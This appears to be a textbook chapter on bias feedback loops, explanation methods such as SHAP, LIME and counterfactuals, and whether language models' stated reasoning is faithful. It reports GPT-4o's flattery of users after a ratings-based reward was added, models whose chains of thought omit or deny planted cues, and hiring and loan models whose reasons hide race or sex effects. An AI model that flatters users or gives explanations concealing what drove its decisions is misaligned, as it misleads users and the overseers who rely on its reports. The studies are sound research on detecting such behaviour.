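The police can also keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the patrol frequency, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz-Thompson method. A discovery then counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67, in A and 1/0.4, or 2.5, in B. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, filtering new records in a similar way brought the program's predictions close to the correct ratio, although they still fluctuated.

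The correction assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in A arrest people for conduct that officers in B ignore, adjusting for the number of patrols leaves that difference in the data.

### When the data are users' approval

Chatbot developers can learn from users' reactions, but people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that caused GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

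OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score well on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, and it released the update anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

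The update reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the system prompt, the standing instructions for each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for flattery to its launch process and said that behavioural problems could now block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

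Flattery is a shift in behaviour, and it becomes bias in the moral sense only if it burdens some groups unfairly. That could happen if people with a mental illness received more harmful encouragement than other users. OpenAI acknowledged a risk to mental health but gave no comparison between groups.

### CVs that models write and models read

People now use language models to write job applications, and employers use them to screen those applications, so one model may evaluate text written by another. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The models mostly chose the model-written description.

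Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour their own writing, using 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were common. They had models write a new summary for each CV from the rest of its contents, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original. The large models strongly favoured their own, with a bias of 67 to 82 per cent. This bias is the difference between two selection rates, so when a model must pick one of two summaries, a bias of 80 per cent means it picks its own 90 times out of 100. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

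A model that chooses its own text over a person's may favour its own writing or model-written text in general, and the comparison can't show which. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) separated the two preferences by reanalysing 21,828 choices from Laurito and colleagues' experiments. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges did so 36 per cent of the time. The models' additional preference for their own text averaged 1.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own.

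The effect is smaller when every applicant uses a model and the employer's system evaluates the whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models score them out of 10. The most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average when the evaluators had only the letters, but the largest average gain was 0.12 when they also had the CVs.

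Even so, the choice of model could lose someone an interview. In the worst pairing, the 25 stronger candidates used a small Llama model and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the stronger candidates lost their places because of this mismatch, in addition to the roughly two who would have lost them anyway because scores vary. The two models that ran on an applicant's own computer did worst. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues argue that this penalises people who cannot pay for better tools. However, they did not study which applicants use which models, and many companies offer free versions of their chatbots.

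These experiments measured how models judge text, not what happens over repeated rounds of hiring. Xu and colleagues suggest that applicants might adopt whatever style the dominant models favour, so that the models' preferences would shape the text they later judge, but they did not test this. They did find that telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17 to 63 per cent.

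### Loops that reduce bias, and ways to break the others

A loop can also correct an error, as when a bank that has lent too freely learns from the defaults it records. Engineers call a loop that corrects errors *balancing* and one that amplifies them *reinforcing*. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues simulated a recommender system that began by underestimating one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users' responses gave the system accurate new information about their interests, and the error disappeared over about 50,000 steps. In another simulation, recommendations changed users' opinions, and the gap between the groups widened. Whether retraining helps therefore depends on what the system's decisions change, such as the data it receives or the opinions of its users.

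Reweighting can correct the police records because each district gets some patrols, but it could not correct LendingClub's data on applicants with scores below 660, because the company accepted none of them and has no records to weight. To learn about such applicants, a lender has to accept some people it would normally refuse, a practice called *exploration*. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration* proposes doing this only occasionally, and only for applicants not too far below the cut-off. If the bank lent to 20 of the 200 recent arrivals and 18 repaid, it would have its first evidence that a score of 0.80 was too low. It would also have two bad debts, from borrowers who defaulted on loans it made partly to learn from them.

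A system can explore without choosing at random. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared two algorithms using applications for professional jobs at a large American company. The ordinary one chose the people with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring one ranked applicants by an optimistic estimate of that chance, so when two people had the same estimated chance, it chose the one it was less certain about.

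| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms retrained as new outcomes came in, but the ordinary one chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had. The exploring algorithm chose more than twice as many as the recruiters, though the share of its choices who were hired was five percentage points lower than the ordinary algorithm's. These hiring figures are partly estimates, because Li and colleagues had to infer whether applicants the company never interviewed would have been hired. They also measured success by the company's own hiring decisions, so any prejudice among its interviewers would have remained in what the algorithms learned to predict.

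When exploration would be too dangerous or costly, a lender can train its model to allow for uncertainty about whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues use actual repayments for accepted applicants. For rejected applicants, they use a near-worst-case estimate based on upper and lower limits for the chance of repayment. In simulated lending, this performed almost as well as training on everyone's outcomes. The method depends on good limits, though, and a bank that has never lent to a group has little evidence for setting them.

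## How is a single decision explained after it has been made?

If a lender can't read the reasons for a refusal directly from its model, it can test the model and build an explanation from the results. This is a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method usually produces after the model has given its output. Two of the best-known methods, Shapley values and LIME, are forms of *feature attribution*, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. A *counterfactual explanation* instead states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

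The methods are easiest to follow on a model so simple that nobody would need them. Suppose version 1 of a lender's model calculates:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at address

Income is in tens of thousands of pounds, and the lender approves anyone who scores 8 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for a year. She scores 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, and the lender refuses her.

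### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted his method to explain predictions, with features in place of people, and called the result SHAP.

The method needs something to compare the applicant with. Suppose that, in round figures, the average applicant earns £40,000, has missed no payments and has lived at the same address for five years. That person scores 13, which is 9 points more than she does. To divide up the 9 points, the lender turns the average applicant into the real one, a feature at a time:

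1. Cutting income to £30,000 lowers the score from 13 to 11, a loss of 2.
2. Adding a missed payment lowers it from 11 to 8, a loss of 3.
3. Cutting the time at the address to one year lowers it from 8 to 4, a loss of 4.

Her address is therefore the main reason for her low score. Five years there would have brought her up to 8 and won approval.

The order of the steps doesn't matter in version 1, because each feature adds or removes its own points regardless of the others. In most machine learning models it does matter, so the method averages over every possible order. Order also matters in version 1 if the lender explains the decision instead of the score. The average applicant starts out approved, and at some step the approval turns into a refusal. The address causes the refusal in four of the six possible orders, income in one and the missed payment in one, so their shares are two thirds,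 one sixth and one sixth. The missed payment removes more points than the low income, but it has the same share of the decision.

The general formula for a feature *i* is:

share of *i* = sum over all sets S of [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S and *i*) − *v*(S)]

Here *n* is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out *i*, *s* is the size of that set, and *v*(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. Changing the address first leaves the approval in place, but changing it after income alone, after the missed payment alone, or after both causes the refusal. Those last three cases have weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to two thirds.

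Lundberg and Lee show that only one method of dividing a prediction into a sum of shares has three desirable properties: the shares add up to the whole gap, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution to the model rises. Someone still has to choose which output to explain and whom to compare the applicant with. The calculation also grows quickly, because each added feature doubles the number of sets of features. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

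### Compared with whom?

A local attribution always depends on assumptions of this kind, according to a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They list several common comparison points, including the population average, examples from the training data, and an input of all zeros. The table shows how the same refusal is explained using four of the survey's comparison points. A minus sign means the feature lowered her score relative to the comparison point.

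| Comparison | Score | Income | Missed payment | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (£40,000, none missed, 5 years) | 13 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Average recent mover (£40,000, none missed, 1 year) | 9 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Average homeowner (£70,000, none missed, 5 years) | 19 | −8 | −3 | −4 |
| All zeros | 0 | +6 | −3 | +1 |

In the first row, the main reason for her low score is her address. In the second it is the missed payment, and in the third it is her income. In the last row, her one year at the address counts in her favour. The model is the same and the arithmetic is correct in every row, so a lender that tells applicants only the main reason could change that reason just by choosing a different comparison.

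The right comparison depends on what the applicant wants to know. If she asks why she did worse than most people, the average applicant is suitable. If she asks why the lender accepted a colleague who had also just moved, a recent mover is a better choice, because her own move doesn't explain why the two were treated differently.

### Features that go together

Correlated features create another ambiguity. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants rent or own their homes, but version 1 ignores this. Half of the applicants rent and have been at their address for one year, and the other half own and have been there for nine, so the average is still five years. The refused applicant rents.

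One way to calculate Shapley values is to change each feature while leaving the others alone. Renting then gets no share, because changing it never changes the score. The other way is to calculate the expected score from the facts known so far. Learning that she rents reveals that she has been at her address for one year, so the expected score falls from 13 to 9. Whichever of the two facts comes first is assigned the whole loss of 4 points, so each gets 2 on average. The missed payment, with 3 points, becomes the main reason for her low score.

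Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but several of their faster calculations assume that the features are independent, so they work in the first way. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways agree only if the features are independent. The first way shows which facts the model uses, though it may test the model on combinations that no real applicant has. The second way picks up proxies, so if career breaks revealed an applicant's sex, it could give sex a share even after the developers had deleted it from the data. That share would not prove that the model used sex. Renting could likewise get a share in version 1, which does not use it.

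Correlation also affects rankings of the features that matter most to a model overall. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no such ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete at once. In the paper's example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio first in the rest. The theorem concerns overall importance across retrained models, so it doesn't affect the calculation for one applicant under version 1. It does matter if a lender's refusal letters quote a general list of "most important factors".

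### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that needs to be accurate only near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by removing words from a text or greying out patches of a picture.
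2. Run each copy through the model and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Close copies count most.
4. Choose a few features and fit a weighted sum of them to the outputs, making the total of weight × (model's output − simple model's output)² as small as possible.
5. Report the coefficients of the simple model as the explanation.

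The score in version 1 is a weighted sum, so if the lender applies LIME to it in the original units, LIME returns the coefficients 2, −3 and 1. The missed payment has the largest coefficient and the address the smallest, although the address was the main reason when the lender compared her with the average applicant. The two results are compatible because, for the address, LIME gives the points per year and the Shapley method gives the points lost by being four years short of the average. But an applicant could easily take either as the answer to "What counted against me most?"

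The choice of neighbourhood matters when the output is not a straight line. Suppose the lender explains the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and varies only the time at the address. The model refuses her at four years or fewer and approves her at five or more. If the lender tries zero, one and two years, the model refuses every copy, so the fitted line is flat and the address gets a coefficient of zero. If the lender tries every whole number of years from zero to ten and weights them equally, the model approves six of the eleven copies. The coefficient is then about 0.14, which wrongly suggests that each extra year would raise her chance of approval by 14 percentage points.

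Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular, even near the case being explained, for any weighted sum to describe it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

A good local fit may still do little to help someone planning to reapply. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (2023), Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their undergraduate grades and entrance test scores. They approximate the network's curved boundary with a straight line, which fits well near the average applicant. According to the line, an applicant with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4.

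Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would fit a new line for that applicant, but they consider this a further fault because different applicants then receive different formulas. This objection is weaker, because a curve's slope changes from place to place, so an accurate local description has to change too. Their example still shows a practical problem, since the approximation is most reliable for small changes and a refused applicant often needs a large one.

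### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation avoids describing the model at all. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They search for an altered input *x′* that is as close as possible to the real input *x* but gets the desired output:

minimise λ × (*f*(*x′*) − target)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real input. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and add up the results. This tends to produce explanations in which only a few features change.

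The refused applicant needs 4 more points. Removing the missed payment would raise her score only to 7, so the lender would still refuse her. The table lists four changes that would get her approved. It uses £10,000 as the typical spread of income, one as the typical spread of missed payments, and two alternative figures for the typical spread of years at address.

| What would have brought approval | Distance if addresses typically vary by 4 years | Distance if they typically vary by 1 year |
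|---|---|---|
| Five years at the address | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| An income of £50,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| No missed payment and two years at the address | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| No missed payment and an income of £35,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The closest counterfactual is five years at the address with the first spread, and a clean payment record and £5,000 more income with the second. All four statements are true of version 1 with either spread, which only determines which of them she hears about.

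Wachter and colleagues showed the same effect with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. One white student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With the simplest measure of distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 20.6. When they adjusted for the spread of each feature, the answer was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With their preferred measure, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

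For the two Black students in the examples, the counterfactual included being white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, although the same network made the predictions. An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore no evidence that race was irrelevant.

A close counterfactual may also be useless as *recourse*, the steps a person can take to get a better decision next time. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, and she would have to wait four more years to reach five at her address. If the missed payment stays on her record, she could still get 8 points with an income of £40,000 and three years at the address. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) built a tool, REASONX, that lets users set limits on what may change and ask for a varied set of counterfactuals. It works directly on decision trees, which reach a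 decision through a series of yes-or-no conditions. For other models it uses a tree that imitates the original, so its answers are only as accurate as the imitation. This advice also applies only to version 1, and the lender may have updated the model by the time she follows it, perhaps in ways its own staff cannot understand, as Hatherley warns.

### How often do explanations disagree?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one had often found that two methods disagreed about the same prediction. They worried when methods differed on which features ranked highest, what order they came in, and whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

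Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They trained a neural network on seven features of defendants scored by COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to be stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features. It was worse still on news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both used the same patches of the image. Their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

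The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the same assumptions, such as the comparison point and the neighbourhood. Version 1 supports their argument, since LIME and the Shapley method gave different main reasons for a formula that anyone can check. In practice, an applicant usually receives one explanation and cannot know what another would have shown.

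### Testing faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. It is easy to test for version 1. The Shapley method attributed a loss of 4 points to her address, 3 to the missed payment and 2 to her income, compared with the average applicant. If the lender resets each of these to the average in turn, her score rises by exactly those amounts.

For a complicated model, nobody has a correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. Researchers often delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. Sarpong and Commey point out that deletion can create inputs unlike anything the model has seen, so the prediction may change because the input is strange. Some researchers therefore retrain the model without those features, but the retrained model is not the one that made the original decision. A cleaner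 test is to plant a word that gives away the answer in the training texts, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation method finds it. This works only for models built for the experiment. The method that scores best also often varies from test to test.

Some early methods failed a more basic check. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly affected a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image-recognition networks with random ones, erasing what the networks had learned. The maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They still outlined the object convincingly, much as an edge detector does without any trained model. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, as those from a faithful method should.

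*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified this result by finding that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. On these, Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant object and passed the modified test. The 2018 finding still shows that a map can look convincing when the model has learned nothing, but not that Guided BackProp always ignores the model.

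A more recent measure tests whether explanations stay the same under small changes. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues add slight noise to the input, duplicate information across features, or switch to a neighbouring version of the model. They call the average change in the explanation its drift, Δ, and define reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), so an explanation that never changes scores 1. When they added noise to brain recordings, SHAP's explanations had a drift of 0.95, which gives a reliability of about 0.51. SHAP also did badly when several features carried the same information.

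These results are weak evidence about faithfulness. Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explanation that is the same for everyone would score a perfect 1. The best-scoring method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction, so its score is not an experimental finding. One of the reported drifts is negative, which should be impossible for a distance. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change sharply, because a small change in the input can move an applicant across a threshold.

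### When is an approximation good enough?

Babic and Cohen conclude that post hoc explanations are "insincere-by-design", because the reasons come from a second model and not the one that made the decision. Defenders reply that an approximation can still be useful. Whether it is useful depends on the question, and the strongest case for using one is to find faults in a model.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Here the explanation only had to raise a suspicion that someone could then check. In another experiment, people without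 expertise used LIME to identify which of two classifiers would work better on new data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also treats explanations as signals to use alongside other tests.

However, people do not always make those checks. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes. They also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists did not understand the explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models.

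To find out whether a particular change would have altered the decision, the lender can run the changed application through the version of the model that made the decision. If the model approves it, the counterfactual is exactly true of that version, however complicated the model is. The applicant can also use the counterfactual to look for errors in her record. If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, she would learn that correcting it adds 3 points but still leaves her one point short.

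A mathematical result supports testing the model directly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider methods, such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the whole gap and which explain the sum of two models by adding their explanations. They prove that, for reasonably flexible models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including finding recourse. Once the task is clear, running the model repeatedly can do better. Suppose, for example, that a more complicated model gives 4 points more for five years at an address than for one. Two years might score a point more than one year, or a point less, and the 4-point share would be the same. The lender can find out which by running the model with two years.

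Post hoc explanations are a poor way to show that a decision did not depend on race or sex. People can construct explanations that conceal a model's reliance on a protected trait. Wachter and colleagues think that statistical analysis of many decisions is likely to be the best way to uncover systematic bias. Even an accurate explanation of the score does not establish whether the decision was justified.

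When the reasons for a decision matter, Babic and Cohen prefer a model that people can understand without a second model to explain it, even if it is less accurate. In their invented law school data, a simple weighted sum misclassified 9 of 150 applicants, while the neural network misclassified 6. The lender with version 1 already uses a model that people can understand. It could send the applicant the formula and the threshold, and she could work out what would have led to approval.

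## Can a language model explain its own decision?

Unlike the lender's scoring formula, a language model can write out reasons for its decision. An employer that uses a language model to screen CVs can ask for a yes or no and a paragraph of explanation. But the model produces that paragraph as it produces any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next token, and no step in that process looks up and reports the calculations behind the answer. The paragraph may describe those calculations well, or it may only resemble what people usually write about such decisions.

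### Reasons before and after the answer

If the model writes its reasons before its answer, they can influence the answer because they become part of the text from which the model predicts it. Researchers call reasoning written this way a *chain of thought*, and developers now train *reasoning models* to write long ones. Reasons the employer requests afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, and may come from a newer version of the model.

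*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that even the same version of a model can give different answers and explanations when it is run again on an identical prompt. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate, so an employer can't assume that the decision would have been the same without the request.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer does not always affect that answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. The reasoning affected the answers substantially more in some tasks than in others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding by Esakkiraja and colleagues that models can settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. When that happens, the reasoning justifies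 an answer the model has already chosen, even though it is written first.

### Planting a cue

To find out whether stated reasons leave out something that mattered, researchers usually plant a cue:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, count the cue as having influenced it.
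4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The disclosure rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue. If 200 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 50, the rate is 25 per cent.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as an expert's supposed answer, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, applied a similar test to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so length is not evidence of disclosure. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions reasoning models that used a hint in a question but denied seeing one.

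Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the cue in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

These figures depend heavily on how the reasoning is graded. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning attributed the answer to the cue. In the other, a keyword search accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, and three other models judged the rest.

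| Cue | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is probably the difference between mentioning an opinion and acknowledging reliance on it. A candidate who wants to know why she was rejected needs an explanation that identifies what the decision relied on.

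DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit and the judge more lenient than in Anthropic's test, and that the provider may have updated the model between the two.

A cue was also acknowledged much more often in the reasoning than in the final answer, in about 87.5 per cent of cases compared with 28.6 per cent, by a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An employer that keeps only the final answer therefore loses much of the useful evidence. Many of the newest commercial models show customers only a summary of their reasoning, so the employer may never have had the full text.

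*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes this test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. An account can be incomplete and still be right about the factors it mentions. But if it omits the influence of race or sex, that omission matters more than anything the account gets right.

### One CV, two sets of reasons

Exam questions with planted cues are artificial. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic instructions could bring out bias in hiring, and they also checked whether the models' stated reasons revealed it. They changed only the name and pronouns on real CVs for information technology jobs, to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short prompts, the gaps between groups were about 2 percentage points or less.

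When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, office locations and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also favoured women, generally by a smaller margin. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's text was causing the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it.

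Those models answered only yes or no. When the commercial models had to write a short chain of thought first, the gap disappeared, so asking for reasons had changed the decisions that the reasons were supposed to explain. The gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent.

Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or sex. The prompt asked for only one or two sentences, which left little room for a full account. But Claude 4 Sonnet, tested separately as a reasoning model, wrote much more. It chose Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity for 63 CVs, but its reasoning did not mention race or sex as a factor in any of them.

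In one pair of CVs, identical except for the name, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker". In both explanations, the model praised about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and leadership, but raised doubts about a career in government and the military and about the CV's layout. It wrote that Williams's core skills were transferable, but that the same background might keep Baker out of the top tier. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who had not seen the other.

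Some of the 63 changes may have been due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently. But chance alone would have favoured each group about equally and could not easily produce a gap of 10 points. An employer investigating one refusal could distinguish chance from the effect of the name by running the CV many times under each name, using the version of the model that made the decision. If 50 runs with Baker's name led to 20 interviews and 50 with Williams's name led to 35, the name almost certainly affected Baker's chances. The employer still could not tell whether he would have got an interview under Williams's name on the day.

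### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside four openly available models. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for otherwise similar prompts about White people. The difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race, and they found one for sex in the same way. While the model assessed a CV, they moved every activation to a neutral point along each direction:

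*v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction, *v*·*u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, so activations at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to 4. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same.

The edit always reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the CV had no name but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black university, even though the researchers had found the direction using different, artificial prompts. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race had been affecting the decisions, which nobody could have learned from the written reasons.

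The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. With realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67 per cent, while Mistral's fell from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but an employer would want to know why a model was accepting so many more candidates. The study covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions.

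### Do other studies find the same thing?

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on the same hiring data, on loan applications and on university admissions. They had a language model suggest features that might matter, rather than choosing which biases to look for themselves. They then added or removed each feature and compared the decisions. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30 per cent of the decisions that changed.

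In hiring, five of the seven models had an unmentioned bias towards women, and five had one towards candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations. The gaps were 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found. Arcuschin and colleagues think the gaps were smaller because the models they tested always reasoned before deciding.

In their loan cases, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. One pair of applications, like the two CVs, differed only in a sentence about religion. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approved one.

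Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception because its responses often discussed applicants' backgrounds. One race-related feature appeared in 67.5 per cent of its responses, compared with 6 per cent of GPT-4.1's. Its reasoning on loans sometimes included a statement that a person's background was irrelevant. Such a statement makes a possible bias easier to notice, but it does not show that the background had no effect.

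The size and direction of the bias vary. Gao and colleagues recorded only one-word decisions and found no significant gap by race or sex in GPT-5.4-mini. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that whether models favour women or men may depend on how the task and the job description are worded. Neither result shows that a biased model would disclose its bias.

### What activations can add

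A model can also carry information about race internally without treating groups differently. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Approval rates were equal for Black- and White-sounding names, but the difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the model's layers. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it back at certain layers, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted. In Gemma, pushing applications with White-sounding names towards the Black average changed decisions much more than the opposite push, while in Qwen2.5 the opposite push had the larger effect.

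Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that checking outputs is not enough, because a hostile prompt or a little retraining could bring the bias out. The finding is less useful to someone refused a mortgage. It shows what the model could do when researchers multiplied the internal difference by as much as 40, but not what it did with her application. Tripathy and Buckmann also failed to trace the difference to specific features using *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split activations into components that people can try to label.

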